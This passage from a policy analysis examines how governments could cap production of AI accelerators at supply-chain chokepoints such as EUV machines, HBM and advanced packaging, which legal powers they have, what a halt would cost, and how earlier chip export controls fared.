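A limit on EUV machines would affect far more than AI chips. Leading chipmakers also use the machines to make phone and PC processors, and memory makers use them to make DRAM, the working memory in computers. In the third quarter of 2026, logic chipmakers accounted for 54 per cent of ASML's equipment revenue and memory makers for 46 per cent, although these figures include older DUV machines.

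Such a limit might hurt other industries before it hurt AI. Suppose AI processors took up a fifth of the world's EUV capacity and ASML stopped delivering machines. Chipmakers could still double their output of AI processors by cutting everything else by a quarter, and they would have good reason to if AI companies outbid phone makers. A freeze on total capacity would therefore slow AI reliably only if governments also controlled how chipmakers used that capacity.

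TSMC could be told to make fewer AI processors while it kept making other chips. That would avoid disrupting the supply of phones and PCs, but inspectors would have to know which designs were on which wafers.

HBM and advanced packaging are better targets on this test because both serve mainly AI accelerators. Akimitsu doesn't divide any stage's output between AI and other customers, so this judgement is based on what the products are for. Some other users would suffer, including scientists who run simulations on the same accelerators. But HBM stacks consist of DRAM chips, so under a cap on HBM the memory makers could probably switch some of their capacity to ordinary memory, which might make PCs and phones slightly cheaper to build.

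### How soon fewer accelerators would arrive

A halt to new EUV machines would be slow to take effect. Chips from a new production line go on sale more than a year after the lithography machine is delivered, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. If ASML stopped shipping at the end of 2026, chip output would keep growing through 2027 as chipmakers brought the 65 or so new machines from 2026 into use.

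The effect would then build up. ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and is considering another 30 per cent in 2028, which Tom's Hardware converts into about 85 and 110 standard EUV machines. Suppose, for illustration, that chipmakers have 300 machines at the end of 2026, all of them keep running, and each new one takes a year to contribute. Chipmakers would have 300 working machines instead of 385 at the end of 2028 (22 per cent fewer), and 300 instead of 495 at the end of 2029 (39 per cent fewer). Chip production would have stopped growing without falling.

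Upgrades could make up for some of the missing machines. ASML says in its 2025 annual report that its current standard EUV machine processes 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for an earlier model. ASML also sells packages that speed up machines already in fabs, which add capacity considerably faster than ordering new machines or building a fab. If upgrades made the 300 machines in the example 10 per cent faster, they would make up for 30 of the 85 machines missing in 2027. A limit on EUV machines would therefore have to cover upgrades.

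An order to stop making AI processors would end the supply within months, once TSMC had finished the wafers already in the fab. If the order also covered unfinished wafers, the supply would end sooner, but TSMC would have to scrap or store them.

For HBM, the delay would depend on which step the memory makers stopped. They make memory chips on wafers and then stack the chips. If they stopped processing new wafers but kept stacking chips, finished stacks would keep arriving for some time. If they stopped stacking, new supply would end much sooner, and TSMC would have to use stacks that it or its customers had stored. An H100 needs five stacks, so a stockpile of 5 million would be enough for 1 million H100s.

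The size of these stockpiles is the main uncertainty. ASML's customers expect demand for their chips to exceed supply until at least 2028, so they probably have little unsold stock. But AI companies would buy whatever chips they could during negotiations over a production limit, so a limit announced a year in advance could have much less effect in its first months than a sudden one.

Stopping packaging should have the fastest effect, because a packaged accelerator only has to be tested, mounted on a board and installed in a server. The effect would probably take weeks, although accelerators in warehouses and finished servers awaiting delivery would make it take longer.

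The table brings these comparisons together. The delays are rough estimates, and only the one for EUV machines rests on a published production time.

| Where the limit applies | Firms that would have to comply | Other products affected | Delay before fewer accelerators arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV optics | Zeiss | Phone and PC processors, ordinary memory | Longer than for EUV machines, because ASML could use mirrors already delivered |
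| EUV machines | ASML | Phone and PC processors, ordinary memory | More than a year; output then stops growing |
| Fabrication of AI processors | Mainly TSMC | Few, if TSMC keeps making other chips | Some months |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Few | Weeks to months, depending on stockpiles |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Few | Probably weeks |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia and its competitors | Few | None until the next generation, if factories keep making existing designs |

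HBM and packaging are the best places for a limit that has to work quickly and spare other industries. EUV machines are better suited to a limit meant to last many years. Someone who broke a packaging limit could resume production almost at once using stored processors and memory, whereas a chipmaker that had gone years without new EUV machines would need more than a year to start using new ones. A coalition might therefore cap HBM or packaging first and restrict EUV machines as a second safeguard.

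### ASML's hold through servicing

ASML could have a faster effect if it also stopped servicing the machines it has sold. Maintenance and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its total revenue of €32.7 billion, and €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 28 per cent of that quarter's revenue. These sales show that chipmakers continue to depend on ASML after they have bought a machine, but because the figures combine upgrades with repairs, they don't show how much maintenance a machine needs to keep running.

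ASML also reuses 90 per cent of the parts that come back from customers and its own factories. A chipmaker cut off from ASML would lose access to these repaired parts as well as new ones. It could take parts from some machines to keep others running, and its own engineers would presumably learn to do more repairs, but the number of working machines would probably decline.

How quickly is hard to say. ASML's high-NA EUV machines, its newest and least mature type, were available for use 84 per cent of the time in July 2026, and ASML was aiming for 90 per cent in the fourth quarter (van Gerven 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*). So they were out of action about a sixth of the time even with ASML's support. Standard EUV machines have been in mass production since 2019 and may well be more reliable.

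If a chipmaker without servicing lost 2 per cent of its machines each month, it would have 78 per cent of them left after a year. If it lost 5 per cent a month, it would have 54 per cent. Both rates are invented, but the difference between the results is why an estimate of ASML's leverage needs evidence about repairs and spare parts as well as its market share.

ASML also couldn't withdraw service from AI chip production alone, because the same machine may print layers for an AI processor and a phone chip on the same day. The chipmaker would decide how to use the machines that still worked, and AI companies could again outbid other customers.

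### What is known about remote disabling

PauseAI claims that EUV machines have remote kill switches, which would remove the delay. But it doesn't explain how the switches work, which machines have them or who may use them, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also include kill switches, but for AI chips rather than lithography machines.

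Even a working switch might not help much to enforce a production limit. If Taiwan were invaded, TSMC would presumably want ASML to disable the machines before the invader could use them. But if TSMC or Taiwan opposed a production limit, TSMC might try to block ASML's access to the machines, for example by disconnecting them from outside networks.

If Taiwan supported the limit, its government could order TSMC to turn off the machines and send inspectors to check, so nobody would need a remote switch. The switch would matter mainly if ASML or the Dutch government wanted to act against a chipmaker's own government. It would then be important to know whether ASML could restart the machines afterwards, since a temporary pause is very different from permanent damage to a fab.

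### Why refusing the newest machines would have little effect this decade

High-NA EUV machines have a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33, which reduces the calculated size of the finest pattern they can print from about 10 nanometres to about 6. TSMC's plans show that withholding only these machines, while still letting chipmakers buy the standard ones, would do little to slow AI in the short term.

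In April 2026 TSMC put off large-scale use of high-NA machines until around 2029, according to IO+'s *Pressure on ASML share price due to postponement of TSMC order* (2026). Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said the machines were too expensive for profitable mass production. Each costs more than €350 million, about twice as much as a standard EUV machine. TSMC instead planned to make its A14 chips on its existing type of machine, with better transistors and other improvements. It expected these chips to perform up to 15 per cent better or use up to 30 per cent less energy.

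ASML (2026) announced in September that TSMC intends to use high-NA machines in mass production from 2030, a firmer date than its previous one but no earlier. Van Gerven (2026), in *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV*, calls this a major shift, because TSMC had spent years playing down the technology's near-term value. If ASML refused to deliver any more high-NA machines, TSMC, which makes almost all advanced AI processors, could still carry out its plans for the rest of the decade.

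Other chipmakers would feel the effect sooner. Samsung plans to use high-NA machines for DRAM by 2028, according to Engadget's *Samsung and TSMC hope AMSL's new machines will help*. Intel already uses them for some layers of its Panther Lake PC processors and plans to use them for its next-generation 14A process in 2028. But according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel has also approved standard EUV machines for the same Panther Lake layers, with matching yields. If Intel lost its high-NA machines, it could make those layers on standard ones, provided it had enough.

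Going without the newest machines could matter much more in the long term. TSMC expects the number of layers that need high-NA to rise as AI leads to more complex transistors. Intel's history shows the risk of falling behind. Techzine's *ASML expects first High-NA EUV-based chips within a few months* (2026) recounts that Intel stayed with DUV more than a decade ago while TSMC prepared for EUV, and that within a few years TSMC was winning Intel's customers. A ban on high-NA machines might therefore slow the improvement of AI chips in the 2030s. ASML would have to withhold its standard EUV machines too to limit how many chips TSMC can make before then.

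## Who could order the firms to stop, and what it would cost

ASML, TSMC and the memory makers are unlikely to stop production unless governments make them. The firms would lose a large part of their income, and competition authorities would probably treat an agreement among the three memory makers to cut output as a cartel. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing memory prices and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. A production limit therefore needs governments that can legally order it and are willing to bear the cost.

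### When a chokepoint gives a government power

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers a theory of when a country can turn its place in the world economy into power over others. Money, information and goods move through networks, many of which have a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. Companies create these hubs for commercial reasons. Large suppliers have lower costs, central ones learn more from their many partners, and newcomers prefer a service that others already use. Customers then find it hard to leave because a rival would have to win over many of them at once.

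A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. One of their two main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank that lost access would have struggled to move money abroad.

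According to Farrell and Newman, a state can use this kind of power only if it has legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and suitable domestic institutions, such as a law that permits the order and an agency that can enforce it. If several states share the hubs, they may have to act together. The United States and its allies could use SWIFT to gather information and to cut countries off, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could gather information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for making companies cut other states off.

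Chip production meets the first condition at several stages. The second is harder to meet, because in these examples a state shuts others out of a hub but keeps using it, while a production limit would also deprive the government's own companies of chips. Officials would need power over domestic business as well as foreign trade, and their own industry would fight them.

### How many governments have to agree

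Making an accelerator requires every stage of production, so stopping one stage completely is enough to stop the supply. But that means stopping every supplier in that stage, which would need the consent of every government that hosts one.

If a product has a single supplier, one government can stop its production. The Netherlands could stop production of EUV machines, and Germany could stop production of the Zeiss optics inside them. The United States might also be able to stop EUV machine production alone, because Cymer, the ASML subsidiary that makes light sources for ASML's machines, is in San Diego. Taiwan could stop most advanced packaging. Stopping HBM production would require both South Korea and the United States. Stopping leading-edge logic production would require those two and Taiwan, since Samsung and Intel can also make it.

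Suppose each government had an even chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance of stopping a stage would then be 50 per cent if it needed one government, 25 per cent if it needed two and 12.5 per cent if it needed three. But a campaigner for a pause could try several stages. With Dutch, German, Taiwanese and joint Korean–American routes available, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.5³ × 0.75, or about 91 per cent. The real chance is surely much lower, because these governments' decisions are not independent. They all listen to Washington, trade with China and have chip companies to protect.

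Restarting production, by contrast, requires every stage, so a government that hosts a sole supplier could prolong a halt after everyone else wanted to end it. Other governments would have reason to worry about that before agreeing to the halt.

A company's headquarters and its factories can also be in different countries. Micron is American but makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. The US government could order the company to stop, and the Taiwanese and Japanese governments could order the plants on their territory to stop. A coalition would therefore have more ways to stop Micron, but Taiwan or Japan could also obstruct an American order they dislike.

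### Power over exports and power over production

Most of the laws governments already use on chips cover exports. An export ban would limit production most where nearly all the customers are abroad, because a firm that couldn't export would soon have little reason to produce. It would do little to limit production in the United States, where many of the largest customers are domestic.

American law reaches furthest. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter piece by Amuse on X, cites the statute that lets the president control exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends this power to goods made abroad. A foreign product can fall under the rule if American technology or software was used directly to make it, or if it came from a plant whose major equipment depends on such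 technology. The manufacturer then needs an American licence if the product is going to a buyer, destination or use that the rule names. The United States applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped making chips for the company.

TSMC uses American equipment throughout its fabs, so Washington could probably write a similar rule for every accelerator TSMC sends to Europe or the Gulf. But export law doesn't cover goods arriving in the United States. To keep new accelerators out of American data centres, the government would need to restrict imports, perhaps under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president do so when imports threaten national security.

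The United States could try to limit production in its own territory under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress renews for a few years at a time. The Act lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence, and the Commerce Department's rules for applying it mention orders to stop or reduce the production of an item. The government set a wartime precedent in 1942 when it halted the manufacture of civilian cars, but it needed those factories to make weapons. A court might doubt that the Act also allows the government to stop production of an item because of what people could build with it.

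In Europe, national governments hold most of the power to stop exports. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* explains that EU members develop and enforce their own export controls, and that the EU has no equivalent of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American controls. The Dutch government would therefore give the order to ASML. It began requiring export licenses for ASML's top DUV machines in 2023 and for two older models in 2024, and EU law allows members to control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. This is hard to reconcile with CSIS's claim that neither the Netherlands nor Japan can impose controls beyond those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-member agreement on goods with military uses.

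A Dutch export ban would stop almost all of ASML's EUV deliveries, because most of its EUV customers are outside the EU. It wouldn't normally cover Intel's fab in Ireland, since export bans don't normally apply to deliveries within the EU. For the same reason, a German ban wouldn't normally stop Zeiss from supplying ASML in the Netherlands. The EU treaties forbid restrictions on exports between members unless a ground such as public security justifies them.

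The Dutch government also has an emergency power over domestic companies. In 2025 it used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to take control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simpler chips, and China retaliated. That law is meant to keep essential goods available, so it would be an awkward basis for restricting their supply.

Taiwan requires permits for exports of strategic high-tech goods, and in 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its list of restricted buyers. Refusing permits for accelerators would stop most deliveries, because the customers are foreign, but TSMC could keep making the chips and store them. To stop production quickly, Taiwan's president could issue an emergency decree, which the legislature would have to confirm within ten days.

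South Korea also licenses strategic exports. Its law on price stability lets the government instruct producers during shortages, as it did with face masks in 2020, but again the aim is to increase supply. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since 2023. It could interrupt supplies from toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron, but it has no sole supplier comparable to ASML or Zeiss.

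| Government | What it could affect most | Existing power over exports | Power to limit production at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Accelerator design, Micron, parts for ASML | Strong, and extends to foreign goods made with American technology | Possible under the Defense Production Act, but open to challenge |
| Netherlands | EUV machines | Strong, and close to a full stop for EUV | Emergency law exists, but for keeping goods available |
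| Germany | EUV optics | Weaker, because the optics go to another EU country | Would probably need a new law |
| Taiwan | AI processors and packaging | Strong, though stocks could build up | Emergency decree, if the legislature confirms it |
| South Korea | HBM | Strong | Emergency powers exist, mainly to relieve shortages |
| Japan | Other chipmaking equipment | Strong | Would probably need a new law |

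A lasting limit would probably need new legislation in every country that limited its domestic production. There is a precedent in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, whose members capped and later ended production of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. But they had substitutes for most uses of those gases, and AI accelerators have no equivalent substitute.

### How far allies follow Washington

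The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2026, shows how difficult it can be to get even friendly governments to act together. It would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and a few other countries. The bill would not limit chip production, but under it the US would ask the Netherlands and Japan to make their leading companies turn away customers, which a production limit would also require.

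The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced in April, gives allies 150 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect as America's. They would have to stop all sales of immersion DUV machines to China, except to existing foreign-owned fabs there, and stop supplying and servicing equipment at the Chinese plants the bill covers. If they didn't, the United States would claim jurisdiction over the equipment and impose the controls itself. The bill lets it do so for foreign goods that contain any controlled American content or are made with American technology, which would cover nearly all modern chipmaking machines.

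The United States already bars American toolmakers from servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do it, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* If the two foreign firms defied the new rules, the United States could fine them, seize their assets or cut them off from American technology.

A later draft, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), extends the deadline to 240 days and requires a licence for servicing but does not require officials to refuse it. Both versions expire after five years. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half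 a century.

The Dutch have cooperated with Washington before. According to Amuse on X, the United States could not block an EUV machine bound for China during Trump's first term because it contained too little American content, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. Rutte's government saw an American intelligence assessment and let the export licence lapse. Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools* reported that the Netherlands brought its rules into line with American ones in 2024 by adding two DUV models to its controls. Japan has also restricted its toolmakers, partly because of American pressure. CSIS describes many of the two countries' steps as discreet, with both trying to limit Chinese retaliation.

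The MATCH Act calls for them to do more, and to do it publicly. In June the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied against it in Washington. He said that restrictions on sensitive technology must be voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. By November his government had formally rejected the bill and called its reach into other countries "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The EU then objected too, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said he would raise the matter with Trump in person. Japan has been less prominent in this dispute, but CSIS expects that new controls on DUV equipment would need lengthy work by legislators in both countries, where domestic politics don't favour closer cooperation with Washington.

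Dutch resistance is partly about money. China provided 33 per cent of ASML's 2025 revenue according to IO+, or 27 per cent according to CSIS. The share fell to 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing in China could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. The Dutch would presumably resist an order to stop all EUV sales even more strongly, since China accounts for only a fifth to a third of ASML's sales.

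But the Dutch are objecting to an American order that would also strengthen American companies against China. They have not had to consider a safety halt that applied to everyone. If the Dutch government were itself afraid of AI, it could order ASML to stop without pressure from Washington. The dispute is better evidence about the limits of coercion than about what allies might accept voluntarily.

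The United States may also be short of negotiators. CSIS says the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many staff, including experts who negotiated earlier export-control deals, and has cut back its contact with foreign governments. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the United States has jurisdiction over much of the chip supply but has been weakening the institution it would need to exercise that jurisdiction.

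### A small coalition and everyone outside it

A production limit imposed by a few governments would still affect countries that refused to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team uses this point to answer the objection that a pause is pointless unless every country joins. It argues that the United States and China, together with countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, could make it very hard for anyone else to develop superintelligence.

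Countries outside the coalition could not buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from it, and their existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. They could not easily rent computing power from members either, because inspectors would monitor the coalition's data centres. Members would share access to computing power for permitted uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. A non-member could face bans on its AI services and wider sanctions. If it seemed to be approaching superintelligence, the coalition could escalate to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or destroying its hardware.

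This would not work if a country that already had a great many accelerators stayed out, so the coalition would need such countries as well as those that host suppliers. The MIRI team accepts that outsiders could also improve their algorithms until they needed fewer chips, but expects this would take a country with little computing power many years.

The nuclear comparisons offer limited reassurance. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and Iran has continued its programme despite repeated sabotage. The world has so far survived North Korea's bomb, but the MIRI team believes a single unaligned superintelligence would be enough to cause human extinction. The coalition would therefore have to be much better at preventing violations than the nuclear powers have been.

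The coalition would also give a few governments a great deal of power. The United States and China, the first two members of the draft treaty's Executive Council, might exempt military projects, interpret the permitted uses generously for their own companies, or raise the limit on chip production when it suited them. Even if they followed the rules, a freeze would favour whichever country had the most accelerators when it began, probably the United States.

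Worries about depending on Washington and Beijing already affect AI policy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that because American and Chinese companies own most of the infrastructure, export controls last only as long as one of those governments wants them. It advises other countries not to entrust their security to AI systems they don't control. The paper is about export controls rather than a pause, but a middle power could easily reach the same conclusion about a production limit and start building its own chip industry.

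The United States and China would each have a strong reason to expose a secret project by the other, which offers some protection against abuse. They would have much less reason to object to an exemption that benefited both. The Netherlands or Taiwan could then threaten to withhold machines or chips, but Taiwan relies on American military support and might not dare. A treaty could give these countries seats on the council, admit inspectors from countries without large AI companies, and end the limit automatically unless members voted to renew it. Each safeguard would reduce the danger of abuse but also give more governments a say over the limit.

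Controlling production therefore still requires bargaining, but among fewer governments. A halt to new accelerators might need only the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, with help from Germany and Japan, far fewer than the roughly 190 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Yet each government would know that the others needed it, and could demand major concessions for joining. Limiting only new chips, and leaving those already installed alone, would reduce the bargaining most.

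### What a full stop would cost

The table uses the revenue the companies reported for 2025. The amounts at risk are approximate, and they give a low estimate of the cost because sales have grown since then.

| Company | Revenue | What a stop to AI accelerators would put at risk | What it could still sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About $216 billion (year to January 2026) | Most of its $194 billion in data-centre sales | Graphics chips for games and other products |
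| TSMC | About $122 billion (2025) | Perhaps $22 billion | Processors for phones, PCs and cars |
| SK Hynix | About 97 trillion won, or $68 billion (2025) | Its HBM sales | Ordinary memory |
| Micron | About $37 billion (year to August 2025) | Its HBM sales | Ordinary memory |
| ASML | €32.7 billion (2025) | Orders for machines that chipmakers want because of AI | Machines for other chips, and servicing |

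Samsung is missing because its total revenue also includes phones and televisions. Adding up the amounts at risk would count some money twice, because Nvidia pays TSMC and the memory makers out of what its own customers pay. It is more accurate to count only sales of the finished products. If Nvidia's $194 billion is 86 per cent of the market, all AI accelerators and the networking equipment sold with them bring in about $225 billion a year.

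The $22 billion figure for TSMC assumes that accelerators provide 18 per cent of its revenue, consistent with the high-teens percentage it reported for 2025. TSMC would therefore lose about a tenth as much revenue as the accelerator sellers. Taiwan would have to give the order, but an American company would suffer the largest direct loss, which might make a stop easier for Taiwan to accept and much harder for the US government.

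If governments stopped EUV sales instead, ASML would lose at least €11 billion a year. That assumes the 65 standard machines it planned to ship in 2026 cost about €175 million each, half the price of a high-NA machine. Chipmakers' losses would come later but affect many more products.

Society would lose the value of the AI services and research that the missing accelerators would have made possible, minus what it would have cost to produce them. Nobody can estimate that value without taking a view on how dangerous the research is. Society's loss would differ from the firms' lost revenue because customers who couldn't buy accelerators would keep the money or spend it on something else, and TSMC's engineers could make other chips. Some companies would gain, such as cloud providers, which could charge more for time on the accelerators they already owned.

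### Why a partial cap could be profitable

A cap that leaves some production in place raises prices, and the higher price can make up for the lost sales. If a producer cuts its output by a fraction f, the price at which it earns the same profit as before, leaving fixed costs aside, is:

new price = unit cost + (old price − unit cost) ÷ (1 − f)

Suppose an accelerator costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000. If the producer cuts output by a quarter, it needs a price of about $36,700 to keep its profit unchanged, and any higher price would increase its profit. It needs $50,000 if it cuts output by half, and $210,000, which few buyers would pay, if it cuts output by 90 per cent. If it stops production entirely, it has nothing to sell but still has to pay for its buildings, equipment and staff.

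Sastry and colleagues doubted that a quota would raise chipmakers' profits, because the few makers of AI chips already charge high prices. This is a reasonable argument about Nvidia, which has little competition and would already have cut its output if that raised its profits. The three memory makers do compete, though, and each has an incentive to produce more than would maximize their combined profits. A government cap on HBM could limit their output and raise prices as a cartel would, but legally. The memory makers might then welcome it, while Nvidia paid more for memory and sold fewer accelerators.

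The memory shortage of 2026 shows how much buyers will pay when supply is tight. Memory prices rose by about 90 per cent in the first quarter, according to CSIS, so producers could have sold 47 per cent less memory and still had the same revenue. But they didn't have to sell less, because the shortage came from demand by data centres, which were forecast to account for 70 per cent of the year's memory demand. Producers had high prices and high sales together, which a cap would not allow.

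The shortage also suggests who would bear the cost of a cap. The largest cloud companies had long-term contracts that gave them priority at premium but stable prices, so the shortage hurt smaller buyers more. Chipmakers expect processors to stay scarce for some years as well, so a modest cap introduced during that time might barely reduce their profits.

### Compensation and lobbying

Governments could reduce the opposition by paying companies to stop. They would need to replace lost profit, not lost revenue, because a company that stops production also saves on materials and manufacturing. If half of the $225 billion in annual accelerator sales were profit for somebody in the supply chain, full compensation would cost about $110 billion a year. Ten years would cost more than $1 trillion, even without compensation for the growth the companies had expected.

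Governments could cover the cost of a partial cap by auctioning permits to produce chips. The auctions would collect some of the extra profit from higher prices, and governments could pass the money to the firms and workers that lost business. A full stop would raise no money, so taxpayers would have to fund the compensation. The countries that host suppliers would also want help with the cost from those that don't, since everyone would share the gain in safety.

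Governments rarely compensate companies for export controls. When the United States began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge and bore the loss itself. But the H20 was one product for one market. Companies facing the loss of their main business would probably sue, and in the United States they could argue that the government had taken their property, which the Constitution requires it to pay for.

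They would also lobby, and recent experience suggests this can work. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it. That is a small fraction of the $2.4 billion Nvidia made from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026.

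Toolmakers also won a concession in the MATCH Act when Congress replaced the outright ban on servicing with a licence. Lobbying kept the bills off the agenda for more than a year, until a scandal at Nvidia in late 2026 turned lawmakers of both parties against the company. A successor to the GAIN AI Act is now due to go into the defence bill alongside the MATCH Act. But by the time of the scandal, Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, so it had less to lose from a ban on selling there. A production stop would threaten nearly all of its business, and many of its customers would oppose it too.

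## What happened when governments cut off chipmaking supplies

Governments have cut off parts of the chip supply chain several times since 2019. Each time, they wanted to keep chips, machines or materials from one country or company, not to reduce the world's output. Even so, these cases are the best evidence on how soon a cutoff takes effect, how much supply gets through anyway and how its targets respond.

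### Japan's controls on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for every shipment of three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride (for etching and cleaning wafers), some kinds of photoresist (the light-sensitive film used in lithography) and a polymer for flexible displays. Japan cited security, but the two countries were also disputing compensation for Koreans whom Japanese companies had used as forced labour before 1945. South Korea bought more than 90 per cent of its photoresist and about 44 per cent of its hydrogen fluoride from Japan.

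For about the first five weeks, Japan approved no shipments, and in August it exported no hydrogen fluoride to South Korea. South Korea's chipmakers still kept their fabs running. Memory was selling badly that year, so they had finished chips in stock and could use materials sparingly. Samsung reportedly got photoresist from a Belgian plant partly owned by the Japanese supplier JSR. Japan's controls didn't cover the plant because they applied only to exports from Japan. South Korean firms learned to purify hydrogen fluoride themselves, and by 2020 the country's imports of it from Japan were more than 80 per cent below the 2018 level. Japan ended the special controls in March 2023.

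South Korea got around the restrictions because other firms and plants could make the chemicals, so the episode is a poor guide to a ban on EUV machines. It is more useful for predicting the effects of restrictions on raw materials, such as the quartz from Spruce Pine. Such restrictions would probably hurt for some months and then weaken as buyers found substitutes.

### Huawei and TSMC

The American order against Huawei in 2020 came much closer to a complete stop. On 15 May the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign fabs made with American equipment. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after that. It could finish wafers already started if it shipped the chips within 120 days, so deliveries ended in mid-September. Huawei could still buy other companies' standard chips until August, when a second rule blocked those purchases too.

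Huawei had prepared for this by building up stocks of chips, parts and other goods. By the end of 2019, the year it went on the Entity List, these were worth about 167 billion yuan ($23 billion), 73 per cent more than a year earlier. The stocks delayed the harm to its business but didn't prevent it. Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, and its revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021. It didn't release another phone with a new advanced processor until August 2023, after SMIC had learned to make such processors.

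Huawei had provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but other customers took over the capacity, and TSMC's total revenue grew by a quarter in 2020. The order changed who received TSMC's chips but did not reduce how many it made, so it was probably much easier for TSMC to obey than a production cap would be.

### The controls of October 2022

In October 2022 the United States extended its restrictions from one company to China's whole chip industry. It restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. Some controls took effect on 7 October, the day they were announced, and most of the rest by 21 October, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). American toolmakers pulled engineers out of Chinese fabs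 within days.

US allies took longer to restrict exports. Japan's equipment controls took effect in July 2023 and the first Dutch ones in September, and Chinese chipmakers bought what they could in the meantime. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, although part of the increase came from old orders that ASML could fill once other customers postponed theirs.

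*Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), gives the most detailed account of the equipment that got through the restrictions. It estimates that a network of fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make the network the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half of the equipment came from American companies.

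Many of these purchases were technically legal because the controls depended on what a company said its fab would make. SMIC had two neighbouring fabs joined by an overhead track that could carry wafers. One was on the Entity List and made advanced chips. SMIC said the other made only older types, so it could import most equipment for that fab freely. Elsewhere, companies that were not on the Entity List built fabs next door to companies that were. Toolmakers also helped weaken the rules. The American firm Lam could not ship a certain etching machine to advanced Chinese fabs from its US factories, but it could sell them the same machine from Malaysia if no Americans took part.

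The definitions in the export rules also caused trouble. The 2022 rules covered the Chinese memory maker CXMT's most advanced DRAM, which had a half-pitch of 18 nanometres. In 2023 the United States changed how it calculated half-pitch, and the same product fell outside the rules even though CXMT hadn't changed how it was made. Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits on AI chips by designing the A800, a version of an existing chip with its connections to other chips slowed to just below the threshold. A year later the United States replaced the connection-speed test with one based on performance density, the computing power in a given area of chip, and extended its licensing rules to 43 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20.

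Patel and colleagues nevertheless think the controls worked. They put China about five years behind in advanced processors, with yields rumoured to be poor. They also think the United States could have done far more by claiming authority over every machine with any American content. They predict that without new parts or servicing, existing Chinese fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". If they are right, servicing gives toolmakers a great deal of leverage. But the three writers were arguing for tougher controls, and no government has tested the prediction.

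The figures for the toolmakers are firmer. American equipment companies had two of their best years under the controls. Lam lost a Chinese memory maker that its finance chief called "perhaps our largest customer", but recovered within a year. The finance chief of Applied Materials said that any machine barred from China would go to another country.

The United States also exempted some plants owned by its allies' companies. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix could keep sending American equipment to their fabs in China until Washington revoked the exemptions in 2025. By then Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants were making about 10 per cent of the world's DRAM, according to *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* (Liu, 2025). The Commerce Department still said it would license the companies to keep the plants running, but not to expand or upgrade them. Governments that limited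 chip production would face similar pressure to exempt any plant that other industries relied on.

### High-bandwidth memory

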